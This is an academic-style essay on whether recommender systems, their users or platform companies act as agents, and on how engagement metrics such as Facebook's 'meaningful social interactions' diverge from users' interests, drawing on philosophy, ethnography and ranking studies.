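The best reason to treat the software as the agent is that it selects what each user sees. No employee makes those selections, and the engineers who wrote the formula could not say what a particular user will see without running the program. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher List (2021) holds that an AI system above a certain level of autonomy is a new agent, distinct from its designers and owners, much as an adult is distinct from her parents. He has in mind systems such as driverless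 cars, drones and automated traders, and he allows that more limited systems may be better viewed as advanced tools. A recommender system is hard to place on this scale because it operates among the public without anyone supervising each choice, as a driverless car does, but can only put items in order.

The fictional network shows how much the software explains. Suppose that its formula since January has been

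score = 10 × P(reply) − 1 × P(hostile)

where P(hostile) is the predicted probability that a moderator would call the post hostile. In December the formula had only the first term. The table gives invented predictions for three posts.

| | Question about tomatoes | Open insult | Insinuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a reply | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Predicted probability that a moderator would call it hostile | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
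| Score in December | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Score since January | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The penalty puts the insult below the question about tomatoes. But some writers notice that their insults no longer reach anyone and try insinuations instead, which rank above both the insult and the question. By June the feed is full of insinuations, which anger readers about as much as the insults did and bring nearly as many replies.

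The software followed its instructions. After the engineers added a penalty for posts that a moderator would call hostile, the predicted hostility of the top posts fell from 0.8 to 0.3. Nothing in the formula refers to outrage. If the software were the only agent, June's feed would count as a success. But the software alone doesn't explain why so many people began to write insinuations.

### The software with its users

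The main reason for drawing a wider boundary is that the writers did part of the adapting. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) uses the term "social machine" for a system in which people perform some of the tasks, and people and technical parts together do what no part could easily do alone. Assembly lines and bureaucracies are both social machines. The people in a social machine deal with one another through a fixed structure, such as a conveyor belt, a set of forms or a website, and may not know what the whole system is for.

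In *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo argue that some social machines are agents. On their undemanding definitions, an agent is any system that can act on its environment. It is autonomous if its own internal processes choose its actions based on its past interactions with the environment, and goal-driven if it meets the better-than-random criterion. None of these definitions requires an agent to be made of one material or to have one part in charge. A video recommender and its viewers together choose what to play next, base the choice on what viewers have done before, and do better than chance at getting them to watch. So the software and the viewers together form an autonomous, goal-driven agent.

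The argument depends on distinguishing the participants, each with her own aims, from the machine as a whole. Something outside the machine can direct it even if the people in it think for themselves. The machine can also direct itself without any participant controlling it.

Amazon's Mechanical Turk is an online service where customers pay strangers small sums for small tasks, such as tagging the faces in photographs. Customers direct the system from outside by deciding what the tasks are, and the system hands them out. On a video service, nobody sets tasks. Viewers watch what they like, and the software uses their choices to select videos for people with similar tastes. The company has decided that it wants people to watch more, but it hasn't decided which video should go to whom. The software and the viewers' choices together determine that, although viewers don't intend to contribute.

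Participants can also serve an aim that they don't share. In the ESP game, the software pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same picture. They can't communicate, and they score by guessing which words the other will use to describe it. If the picture shows a dog on a beach, the best move is to type something obvious like "dog". The players want points, but whenever they agree they also produce a reliable label for the picture, which was very useful when computers were bad at recognising images. After a four-month experiment, the game's inventors, von Ahn and Dabbish, suggested that it could label every picture in Google's image search. They estimated that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million pictures in a month, which assumes that each pair plays day and night and labels nearly four pictures a minute.

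The strongest version of the claim is that such a machine has emergent goals, which neither its designers nor its users set and which can drift as different people join. But Cristianini and colleagues also say that an outside designer normally sets an agent's goal, and that this need not make the agent less autonomous. They give the example of eels, which all migrate to the Sargasso Sea. No eel chose the destination, but each finds its own way there. This is a good defence of autonomy in how an agent pursues a goal, but it doesn't show that the machine has goals of its own.

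The two statements are compatible only if "goal" has two meanings: the objective a designer gives the machine, and the machine's net effect. The ESP game had a goal in the first sense, which was exactly what its designers wanted but was not the players' goal. Cristianini and Scantamburlo illustrate the second sense with university rankings, which were introduced to make universities more accountable. Universities responded by hiring "ranking managers" and bending their internal rules to raise their scores. Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite Beer's slogan about purpose and conclude that the system's goal had changed. But the ranking managers look more like a side effect, because if universities stopped hiring them, nothing in the ranking system would act to bring them back.

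Outrage on the fictional network is a better candidate for an emergent goal, because it did come back after the company pushed it down. But replies came back with it. Suppose that someone invents a kind of puzzle that readers answer 12 percent of the time. Puzzles would score 1.2 and go to the top of the feed, writers who want an audience would start to post them, and outrage would decline without any further penalty. If that is what would happen, the software and its users together are pursuing replies, and outrage is only a means. The engineers chose replies when they wrote the formula. So the case supports treating the software and its users as one goal-directed system, but the goal is one that the designers set and then failed to restrain. (Some writers may want anger for its own sake, such as a politician who gains votes from it. That goal belongs to them.)

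Facebook's users seem to have adapted in much this way. In 2018 the company rebuilt its ranking around "meaningful social interactions", using an internal points system in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), which draws on internal documents, reports that the company's researchers later found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 percent. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but "you use what works". These are the parties' own accounts, and it suited them to blame Facebook. About fourteen months after the change, the journalism site Nieman Lab reported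 on how angry the platform had become, but warned that the same material might have become popular even without the algorithm.

Outsiders can rarely test this on a real platform, partly because companies increasingly restrict access, as *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) points out. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built an artificial platform instead. A language model played 500 users with personalities drawn from a survey of American voters. The users could post, repost and follow one another. Only about 8 percent of follower ties crossed party lines (calculated from the index the paper reports). A tenth of the users had at least three-quarters of the followers, and the more partisan users had slightly more influence.

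They then tried six changes, one at a time. Replacing the popular posts with recent ones cut the largest account's following from about 203 to 56 but strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Promoting posts from the other party had little effect. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened the link and raised cross-party ties to about 13 percent, but concentrated attention on a small set of posts. Larooij and Törnberg suspect the cause is a feedback loop in which people react to provocative posts, their reactions bring new followers to the people who wrote them, and those followers see and spread more of the same.

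If they are right, the ranking formula alone does not explain such patterns. The simulation is only suggestive, though, because it measured partisanship rather than anger, and the original link between partisanship and influence was weak (correlations of about 0.1). The four ranking changes also applied only to posts from strangers, which made up half of each user's timeline, so it isn't surprising that much of the pattern survived. And a pattern can persist without anything pursuing it, just as a traffic jam often re-forms on the same stretch of road after the police clear it.

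Designers also have more control over some social machines than others, and they have a lot over an auction. Say three people value a guitar at £300, £450 and £600, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Nobody can gain by bidding less than the guitar is worth to her, so it goes to the person who values it most, for £450, even though each bidder only wanted a bargain. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design. No one has a comparable rule for reducing outrage. An auction's rules apply directly to bids, whereas a platform has to rely on proxies for outrage, which people can learn to get around.

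### The company

A company has a clearer boundary than a crowd of users. It includes its directors, staff and procedures, but not its users, who hold no post and take no orders. Senior people set its goals, and they or the owners who can replace them may change those goals. Cristianini and Scantamburlo would count a company's bureaucracy as a social machine too, but a company, unlike a feed and its users, can meet to discuss whether its goal is a good one.

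Many philosophers think that an organisation like this can itself be an agent, over and above its members. Building on his book with Philip Pettit, List holds that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on the first in pursuit of the second. The fictional network has a survey report showing that users are angry, a target for reducing that anger, and engineers who change the feed when the survey results don't match the target.

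List argues from two premises that this is more than a metaphor. First, we can't make sense of what firms and states do unless we treat them as agents, as economists and political scientists already do. Second, if we need a property to explain something, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real, which is how physicists reason about electromagnetic fields. The argument excludes the pedestrians on a street, since calling them an agent explains nothing. It also excludes workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

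The obvious objection is that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for what its managers, directors or shareholders intend. List and Pettit base their reply on a problem with voting. Suppose three executives of the fictional network vote on whether to accept fewer replies to make the feed calmer.

| | The feed is making people angry | If it is, we should accept fewer replies | We should accept fewer replies |
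|---|---|---|---|
| Head of research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of growth | Yes | No | No |
| Head of product | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each executive is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To avoid contradicting itself, the company needs a procedure other than majority voting on every question. If it votes only on the reasons and accepts whatever follows, it will accept fewer replies, although two of its three executives oppose this. The company's position still depends on the executives' views, but on their views about the reasons rather than the conclusion. In extreme cases, an organisation can hold a position that none of its members shares.

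This reply works best when power is spread out. If one person can overrule everyone else, the company's intention is nearly the same as that person's, so the shorthand is accurate enough. Facebook was closer to one-person control in 2020. According to Hagey and Horwitz, data scientists had found that removing the formula's boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains helped reduce false content about civic and health topics. Facebook removed the boost for those topics, but Mark Zuckerberg resisted going further. A manager's memo recorded the condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", where MSI stands for meaningful social interactions. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) had already reported similar refusals. Facebook denied that its ranking was the source of the world's divisions,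 which in the United States had been growing for decades. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why the company turned down a change that its own staff expected to help.

If the company is the agent, the recommender system could be part of its decision-making, as a department is. Like a department, the software is given a target, makes many decisions that nobody above it reviews, and can be reorganised or shut down. It also holds information that the company acts on but no employee has, such as how likely a particular nurse is to reply to a particular post. List describes group agents as AI systems that run on social rather than electronic hardware, and expects the boundary between the two to blur as organisations rely more on technology.

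But List also points out that people make up a group agent, whereas they usually only design and operate an AI system. This counts against the comparison, because a department consists of people and can tell the board that a target is misguided, as Facebook's data scientists did in their memos. A recommender system can't tell anyone that a penalty on hostile wording is missing the insinuations. It is more like a bank's formula for approving loans, which makes decisions in the bank's name without being one of its members. On this view, the feed is the company's own conduct, even when no employee foresaw what would be in it.

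### Doubts about whether platforms are agents at all

In *You Are Not An Algorithm*, Smith (2021) says that social media platforms are not intelligent beings, and are "not beings at all". If they seem to do what intelligent beings do, he thinks this is evidence only of their builders' intelligence. He mainly argues against the idea that people are like algorithms, which he compares to building a stove that regulates its own temperature, noticing that our bodies do so too, and concluding that we must be stoves.

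Smith and Cristianini disagree less than they appear to. Cristianini and colleagues count a thermostat as an autonomous agent, so they would say the same of Smith's stove, but they don't claim that either one thinks or feels. Their definition doesn't address whether a system has a point of view, which is what Smith cares about. His denial that there is a point of view is convincing for the software, and also for the software with its users, since the users' points of view don't combine into another one. It's less clear that this denial matters for companies. A company probably has no experiences either, but the people who act for it can understand a complaint and change its policy in response.

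Other sceptics doubt that there are group agents of any kind. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which individuals align their intentions with one another. On such an account, one could describe everything the fictional company did in January as the coordinated acts of particular managers and engineers. That description would be complete, but it would be a poor way to predict what the company will do after half of them have left, because the targets and procedures may be much the same.

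If "the algorithm wants" is shorthand for what managers want, a feed should produce what its managers want. In the fictional case it did not, at least until June, because the managers sincerely wanted less outrage and the feed kept producing it. The same seems to be true of X's ragebait, if the company's former head of product is right about the cause. The shorthand fits Facebook in 2020 much better, because by then the person in charge knew of a remedy and had said what he would not give up for it.

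### Finding out which explanation is right

The fictional company could learn a lot about the cause of the problem by trying to fix it. Its engineers might start by training the hostility predictor to recognise insinuations. If outrage then falls and stays low, the cause was a weak predictor, and the users and the company's priorities aren't needed to explain the outrage.

If outrage falls and then returns a few weeks later in a new style, the writers are adapting faster than the engineers can respond. The company would then have to change what the writers gain, which it could do by halving the weight on replies from 10 to 5. The calm question about tomatoes would score 0.20 and the insinuation 0.15, so the question would come first even with the old predictor. A writer who found a subtler insinuation would also gain less from it than before.

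This remedy would cut replies to the top post by more than half, because the insinuation had a 9 percent chance of a reply and the question about tomatoes has a 4 percent chance. The software can't decide whether a calmer feed justifies the loss, and the users have no say in it. If the managers look at the figures and keep the weight at 10, the outrage in July will have a different explanation from the outrage in June, because the company will have chosen to accept it.

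## Whether a platform is a place, a tool or another party

The users of the fictional network don't know about the weight on replies. Suppose one of them opens her feed in July and sees a post at the top insinuating that her town's mayor takes bribes. How she interprets it depends partly on what kind of thing she thinks the network is.

She may think of the platform as a place, like a market square with a noticeboard. Because a place is shared, she expects other people to find much the same things there, under rules that apply to everyone, and she takes the post's position as a sign that the town is talking about the mayor. She may think of it as a tool, like a torch, which serves whoever holds it. If it gives her something she didn't want, she assumes that she used it badly or that it is broken. Or she may think of it as another party, like a salesman, who can be useful to her but also wants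 something, so she asks herself why he is showing her this.

People will believe too much of a salesman's leaflet if they take it for a public notice, and they will distrust information that nobody has slanted if they treat the noticeboard it's on as a salesman.

### What the word "platform" suggests

The word "platform" suggests a place. Coyne (2019) quotes a 2010 article by the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who listed railway platforms, diving platforms, oil rigs and platform shoes among the things that share the name. Programmers had borrowed the word for systems on which others could build software. By 2010, companies such as YouTube and Facebook were starting to apply it to services where people mostly talk and post.

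Gillespie (2017) argues in *The Platform Metaphor, Revisited* that the word "platform" suited these companies because it promised users an open field, advertisers a wide space in which to put products next to popular content, and regulators an impartial conduit. Helmond and van der Vlist explain in *Platform* that the promise to regulators was valuable because a company that merely carries what its users say can hope to avoid liability for it.

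Gillespie objects that the word "platform" suggests a flat surface, like a railway platform, where nobody sorts the passengers, although sorting is the central service these companies provide. The word also suggests a single crowd, but Facebook's two billion users at the time belonged to many communities with conflicting needs. It suggests that the owner is no more responsible for the users than a station is for its passengers. And because the space under a platform is empty, the word makes it easy to forget the engineers who write the ranking and the moderators who remove posts. Gillespie doesn't propose abolishing the word, but he tries out alternatives, including shopping malls, bazaars, amusement parks and vending machines.

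### Four kinds of place

The public square is the most flattering comparison for a platform. It fits much of what people do on social media, where strangers meet and argue in front of an audience. But in a square, people standing side by side hear the same speaker, and the speaker can see how many have stopped to listen. A personalised feed shows each user posts from different people. A woman whose post gets no replies can't tell whether people read it and didn't care or the software showed it to almost nobody.

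A shopping mall resembles a platform in some ways. A company owns it, can throw people out, and arranges it to make money, for instance by putting the two biggest stores at opposite ends so that shoppers walk past the smaller ones. But every shopper walks through the same building, and changing its layout requires construction. To resemble a feed, the mall would have to put a different shop behind the same door for each person who opened it, depending on where that person had lingered before. Shoppers could then no longer warn one another about the layout.

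A platform can resemble a company town, where one employer owns the houses, the shop and the streets as well as the mine. Residents depend on that employer, have no vote on its rules, and would have to give up their neighbours as well as their jobs to leave. A trader who finds all her customers through one online marketplace is in a similar position. Most platform users are less dependent, since they can switch apps without moving house. But residents of a company town can more easily notice a price rise and complain about it together, because they all see the same price for flour in the company shop.

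In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) uses "Algorithmic City" only as shorthand for the network of social relations that software mediates. He denies that this network is a space apart from the physical world. When a man sells his bicycle to a stranger through an app, the two use the app to deal with each other, but they don't enter a separate place.

### Software in the middle of a relationship

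Lazar is cautious because cities and software exercise power over people differently. Streets and laws set limits from the outside. Within those limits, people deal with one another directly, and they can also break a law and risk the penalty. Lazar calls this extrinsic power and compares it to the banks of a river. Software that carries people's dealings has what he calls intermediary power, which is more like the bonds between the water's molecules. The software is part of the relationship itself, so it determines what the people in it can do to each other at all.

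In Horizon, Meta's virtual world, some users were groping other users' avatars, the figures that represent them. Meta responded by giving every avatar a boundary that others could not cross, so it did not need to ban groping and punish offenders. A feed's ranking formula is a milder control that is also built into the platform. Someone can still post an insult, but the formula determines whether it reaches anyone.

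Lazar describes three directions in which this power runs. The people who design and deploy the software have power over its users, whom they can promote, bury or ban. The software also gives some users power over others, whom they can harass or deceive. Lazar thinks many, perhaps most, online harms come from other people in this way. Over years, changes in how people deal with one another alter wider structures, such as markets, friendship and political debate.

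Go-betweens existed long before software, but Lazar thinks software is unusual because it combines a matchmaker's adaptability with the reach of a law. Like a platform, a matchmaker learns what two people want and adapts what she tells each of them, but she can handle only a few couples. Laws and languages shape millions of relationships, but nobody can rewrite them overnight. Facebook's ranking shaped what billions of people saw, and Mark Zuckerberg could decide to change it.

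This explains well why the place pictures fail, and it doesn't require software to have a mind. Lazar needs only a system that represents its surroundings and acts in them towards some goal. When he says that an intermediary has power over people, he usually means that it gives power to the people who built or deployed it. In that case, the other party the user faces is human, and the software is a tool. He makes an exception for systems whose decisions materially affect people in ways that the designers and deployers can't foresee and control. He says such a system exercises power itself, though it needn't be morally responsible for anything.

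His main examples of the exception are chatbots that interpret vague principles for themselves. A recommender system is a less clear example. Nobody at the fictional network could have foreseen that this woman would see this post about this mayor, but the managers could have made such posts rarer by changing one weight. Whether they had control depends on whether we mean control over the single post or over the general pattern.

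### From a tool to a trap

Recommender systems started out as something closer to the user's own tool. The anthropologist Nick Seaver (2018), in *Captivating algorithms*, relates that researchers in the mid-1990s built them to help people find their way through large collections of messages, films or music. Researchers judged a system by how well it predicted the ratings that users would give, and their standard measure was the root mean square error,

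RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Suppose a system predicts that a viewer will give three films 4, 3 and 5 stars, and she gives them 5, 3 and 3. The errors are −1, 0 and 2, their squares are 1, 0 and 4, and the square root of the average of those squares is about 1.29 stars. The error is measured against the viewer's own ratings, so the system does better only by predicting them more accurately.

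In 2009 Netflix paid a million dollars to a team that had cut this error by 10 percent, but it never used the winning algorithm. The algorithm was unwieldy, and the company was moving from posting DVDs to streaming, where it wanted subscribers to keep watching and keep paying. There were also scientific reasons to drop the measure. People often gave the same film different ratings on different days, and beyond a certain point, reducing the error did not make users more satisfied. Researchers began to rely on logs of what people played, skipped and abandoned, and to count continued use as evidence of satisfaction. Seaver calls the new standards "captivation metrics", which include the number of daily users and the length of each visit.

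Between 2011 and 2016, Seaver interviewed and observed people in the United States who built music recommenders. The chief scientist of one streaming company, whom he calls Mike, told him that the service played only hits to new listeners at first: "I'm just trying to get you hooked." Once they had stayed long enough to generate data, the system could adapt to their tastes. Mike also believed he was working in his listeners' interest. Remarks like these show what builders were aiming for, but not how many listeners got hooked.

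Seaver takes the word "hooked" seriously and compares recommenders to animal traps. He draws on Otis Mason, a curator who surveyed indigenous American traps in 1900 and observed that each one contained a careful study of the animal's habits, tastes and weaknesses. A trap works only if the animal steps towards the bait, so it is hard to say whether traps persuade or force. Seaver thinks arguments about whether an app leaves its users free often run into the same difficulty.

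A trap is also hard to sort into tool, place or party. The hunter made it as a tool, the animal meets it as part of the surroundings, and it carries out the hunter's plan while he sleeps. A trap can also be as large as a landscape. Hunters in the Kalahari plant bushes that steer prey towards snares, so the animal is in some sense caught before it reaches one. Seaver extends the idea to the systems people live among, writing that "an infrastructure is a trap in slow motion". People caught in this slow way are also hosted, under conditions that both help them act and limit what they can do.

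Comparing platforms to traps explains well how surroundings can serve someone else's purpose. The comparison fits less well in that a trapped animal gets almost nothing in return, while a listener gets music she enjoys. Seaver acknowledges this when he notes that people want to be captivated. He does not think people can escape every trap, and would rather they took over existing ones and put them to new uses.

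### Why a user might fail to notice an opponent

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Barnaby Crook argues that recommenders have the properties that make an agent hard to deal with but lack most of the cues by which people recognise one. On this view, people can fail to guard against recommenders, much as an animal fails to avoid a trap it doesn't recognise.

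Crook collects the properties that philosophers, biologists, psychologists, social scientists and AI researchers associate with agency, and reduces them to eight dimensions. A system's "agential profile" is how much it has of each. He describes a recommender by its profile and doesn't try to decide whether it is an agent. His example is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose videos on a service like YouTube, with watch time as the reward.

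| Dimension | Meaning | The video recommender | A cue for recognising agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Starts actions without outside prompting | Low to moderate: it works unsupervised, but only when a user opens the app | Yes |
| Goal-directedness | Reliably brings about certain outcomes in varied conditions | High | Yes |
| Reflexivity | Reflects on its own goals and reasons | Very low | No |
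| Structural coherence | Has parts that work together | High | No |
| Embodiment | Has a physical body in an environment | Very low | Yes |
| Flexibility | Adjusts its behaviour to the context | Moderate to high | No |
| Learning | Changes its behaviour with experience | Fairly high, though it needs far more data than an animal | No |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinates earlier and later actions | Low to moderate: it can plan a sequence but has no lasting memory of its own | Yes |

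These levels are Crook's rough estimates. A system that only predicts the next response, as most deployed systems did in 2022, would do worse on temporal coherence than his example.

Crook argues that people recognise agents automatically. A runner who meets a growling dog sees at once that it wants something, and she slows down or takes another path. Crook calls this "negotiating" the dog's agency, which means dealing with it while still achieving her own goals. The dog's body and movements are part of the danger and also alert her to it. Learning, flexibility and well-coordinated parts also make an opponent harder to deal with, but they can't be seen from outside. A recommender has plenty of these, but no body or movements to put anyone on guard.

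Goal-directedness is one of Crook's cues, and the recommender rates high on it, which is awkward for his argument. He says only that the two sets of properties partly separate, and that people usually need a combination of cues. He could add that viewers rarely see the goal, because they see one video after another while the company sees the rising total of minutes watched.

Failing to notice an agent does no harm if the agent's goals match ours. Crook therefore also defines an adversarial system, adapting a textbook definition from artificial intelligence. System A is adversarial with respect to system B if A behaves as if it were maximising some measure whose value depends on B acting against B's own higher-order goals. Higher-order goals are the aims a person adopts on reflection, and they usually take coordinated effort over time to reach. Crook argues that without some idea of such goals,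 nobody could act against her own interests, because whatever she freely did would count as what she preferred.

He gives a rough test for acting against such a goal. Behaviour x is contrary to goal y if

P(achieving y, having done x) < P(achieving y, having done x′)

where x′ is a reasonable alternative. Suppose that a viewer has decided to learn a guitar piece by the summer. If she practises most evenings, she has a 60 percent chance of managing it, and if she watches strangers' quarrels instead, she has a 20 percent chance. Watching quarrels is then contrary to her goal. Say she can spare half an hour for videos before practising but stays for an hour and a half. The first 30 minutes raise the app's total without costing her anything she cares about. The last 60 raise it only because she isn't practising. With respect to her, the app is adversarial for that last hour. With respect to a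 neighbour who has his evenings free and is happy with how he spends them, it isn't adversarial at all.

Crook's definition doesn't require ill will, and nothing in the app has to represent her goal. The definition is so broad that a friend who loves her company and keeps inviting her out would qualify, since their time together also depends on her not practising. I think it identifies a conflict of aims rather than an enemy, and the conflict becomes worrying only when the other side is much better at getting its way.

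Crook then sets four conditions for saying that a system's profile helps to explain a harm, and applies them to compulsive overuse of apps. First, someone must be harmed by acting against her higher-order goals while using the system. Many users report spending more time on these services than they would like, and heavy use is correlated with poorer mental health, though the correlation doesn't establish which causes which.

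The system must also be adversarial towards that person, in Crook's sense. He argues that services funded by advertising depend on attention, and that their recommenders behave as if maximising time spent or something close to it. This is an inference from behaviour, because companies often keep secret what their recommenders actually maximise.

Another condition is that the person would have suffered less harm if the system had lacked its agent-like properties. Crook cites one study that found recommender use increased excessive viewing on video sites, and another that linked personalisation to attachment and then to addictive behaviour among users of the Chinese app WeChat. He considers goal-directedness, flexibility and learned strategies the most plausible explanation. But the findings he quotes concern recommendation and personalisation in general, and don't separate those properties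 from simpler causes, such as an endless supply of videos.

Finally, the person must have come to more harm than she would have if she had recognised the system as an agent. The argument depends on this condition, because otherwise a powerful recommender would be enough to explain the harm and the missing cues would be irrelevant. Crook calls it the most contentious condition. His evidence is that people respond differently to a system depending on how researchers describe it, for example as a computer program or as AI. He admits that this is "merely suggestive evidence" and asks for further experiments.

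A direct experiment would show two groups of viewers the same feed and give one group notices that the feed is trying to take up their time. The other group would get equally frequent notices about something irrelevant, since any interruption might break a habit. Written notices might still not test Crook's claim, which is about automatic recognition, because a viewer can believe a notice without feeling that anyone is there. An animated character that visibly picked each video might be a closer test, but viewers might also keep watching because they enjoyed the character.

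Crook suggests that if recognition turns out to protect people, the law could require companies to tell users that they are dealing with a partly agent-like system. He grants that other people make the opposite mistake of crediting AI with too much agency. He thinks neither "tool" nor "agent" gives people good intuitions about these systems.

### Teenagers who did notice

Some users seem to recognise the algorithm as another party. In 2017 a Canadian research team studying privacy asked 18 teenagers aged 13 to 16 to keep a week-long diary of the photographs they took, sort them by how widely they would share them, and discuss their choices in interviews. Steeves (2025) returned to the interviews in *Networked Communities and the Algorithmic Other* and found that the teenagers talked about the algorithm and dealt with it "as if it were another subject".

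They studied what each app seemed to favour and posted it. They agreed that Instagram wanted "artsy" pictures, so they posted artsy pictures whether or not they liked them. One girl posted a photograph of the Harry Potter cast because she expected it to do well, although she wasn't a fan. Another, whose page had a white theme, nearly posted a picture of an empty white bookcase. She kept it to herself after noticing a small anime figurine on the top shelf, which would have revealed something she really cared about.

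Steeves calls this a reverse Turing test. In Alan Turing's test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. These teenagers knew the algorithm was a machine but still attributed human characteristics to it, such as preferences they could work out and satisfy.

This complicates but doesn't refute Crook's claim that users fail to notice an agent. The teenagers were choosing pictures to post, and could work out what the algorithm rewards from the likes and followers they got. People who only watch don't get that visible feedback, just another video. Crook also means an automatic impression, whereas the teenagers had reasoned their way to a theory. And the study had 18 participants, most of them girls, so it can show that some young people think this way but not how common it is.

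In the interviews, recognition also protected the teenagers' privacy more than their time and attention. It made them cautious about what they revealed. They kept pictures of their families off public pages, checked group photographs with everyone in them, and saved their most personal conversations for when they met. But all of them kept up their Snapchat "streaks", unbroken runs of daily photographs, even when it was a nuisance. An alert often woke one girl just before midnight, and she would get up, cover the lens with her hand and send the blank picture. She was very clear that the app wanted something from her, and she still complied. If her case is typical, a notice that a feed is partly an agent might make people more guarded about what they reveal without making them watch less.

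### A casino floor and a personalised feed

The teenagers treated Instagram both as a place to be seen and as something to please. Whether it makes sense to treat it as both depends on whether "a place that acts on its visitors" is a coherent category.

A casino floor is a place that serves the objective of another party, the casino's owners and staff. The owners arrange the machines, lights and exits to keep people playing, and Seaver notes that slot machine designers use methods much like those behind habit-forming apps. But on any given evening, the floor is the same for everyone. It doesn't change when a visitor gets bored with slot machines, and two friends can walk round it together and point out the tricks. The casino does adapt, because managers study the takings and move the machines, and staff may bring a free drink to a gambler who looks ready to leave. However, these are the acts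 of people, whom a visitor can distinguish from the floor itself.

Suppose a casino floor rearranges itself for each visitor. The next machine a visitor reaches is always the one she would play longest, and when she slows down, a different one replaces it. Her friend, a few steps behind, sees a different arrangement. The floor is still a place, since she can meet people and find things to do there. It also acts as we expect another party to act, since it responds to her in particular and in a way that increases a quantity she didn't choose. It can be both because "place" describes what people can do there and "party" describes how it responds to them.

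A personalised feed is like the second casino. The category rightly excludes a chronological list of posts, which is only a place, even if a company owns it. It also excludes a hotel room that learns how warm each guest likes it. The room responds to guests, but for their own purposes, so it is a place that works as a tool.

The category is unnecessary if a feed can be separated into a place (the posts and the people) and a party (the company, with its software) that arranges it. This separation works for a shop, where a customer can ignore the shopkeeper and look along the shelves herself, but not for a feed that offers only the company's ranking, because everything the user sees has already gone through it. Lazar makes a similar point when he says that people can refuse an intermediary's terms only if someone has designed in a way to refuse. If the company adds a button for a plain list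 in order of time, the user can see the posts without the ranking, and the category is no longer needed for that feed.

The woman who found the insinuation about her mayor can treat the network as both. The people on it are real, as in any place, and some may know something about the mayor. But the post's position in her feed isn't evidence that the town is talking about him, because the software put it there based on a prediction of how she would respond. She could ask a neighbour what is at the top of his feed.

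## How a platform's objective and its users' interests come apart

A feed that optimizes a metric its user didn't choose does her no harm if the metric rises only when she benefits, which is often the case. For example, someone who watches ten piano lessons in a row probably wanted to watch them.

Suppose a man opens a video app to find out how to fix a dripping tap, watches for an hour and regrets it. The hour could have gone wrong in four ways. The company may treat viewing time as a sign of satisfaction, when he was searching through bad videos for a good one. He may have found a good one immediately and then kept watching videos he hadn't meant to watch. The company may have known that a short video would suit him best but shown him long ones because it earned more from their advertisements. Or he may have the app only because all his friends do, although most of them would prefer that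 nobody had it.

| Route | What goes wrong | If the company cared only about its users |
|---|---|---|
| A poor proxy | The measured quantity misses what users value | It would look for a better measure |
| Divided users | People act on impulses that conflict with their considered wishes | The problem would remain for as long as the company judged by behaviour |
| Other paying parties | The company serves advertisers or sellers at its users' expense | The problem would end |
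| A collective trap | People use the service because others do, though many would prefer that nobody did | The problem could remain even with a perfect ranking |

Several of these problems may contribute to the same bad hour on a platform, but they need different remedies. For example, better surveys could fix a poor proxy but wouldn't free users from a trap.

### Counting the wrong thing

Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking is a well-documented case of a proxy that went wrong. According to internal documents, the company's points system for "meaningful social interactions" gave one point for a like and 30 for a substantial comment. In an invented example, a photograph of a new baby with 200 likes and 2 substantial comments would score 260, while a post accusing a school of hiding a scandal, with 40 likes and 15 substantial, furious comments, would score 490. The score doesn't depend on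 whether commenters were glad to have seen the post.

Even a carefully considered comment can be a poor sign that the commenter benefited from seeing the post. A parent may be right to answer a false accusation about her child's school and still not want to see more posts like it.

The documents don't establish how much anger the new weights caused, because they record what Facebook's researchers concluded and what political parties told them, not a comparison of the same users with and without the change. They are better evidence of what the company knew. In 2018 its managers could have made an honest mistake about what comments meant. By 2020 its own data scientists had explained part of the problem, and Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to lose many interactions to fix it, so that mistake alone no longer explains why the ranking stayed as it was.

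### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a newest-first ranking for the same people. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each post, with the two sets mixed in random order. One question was whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent).

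Revealed preferences are what people's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences are what they say they want when asked. Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of behaviour, so if the two kinds of preference agreed, people should have said they wanted the posts it selected.

| | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
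| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

(A standard deviation here is a measure of how much users' newest-first lists differed from one another, so 0.47 is a moderate difference and 0.06 a tiny one.)

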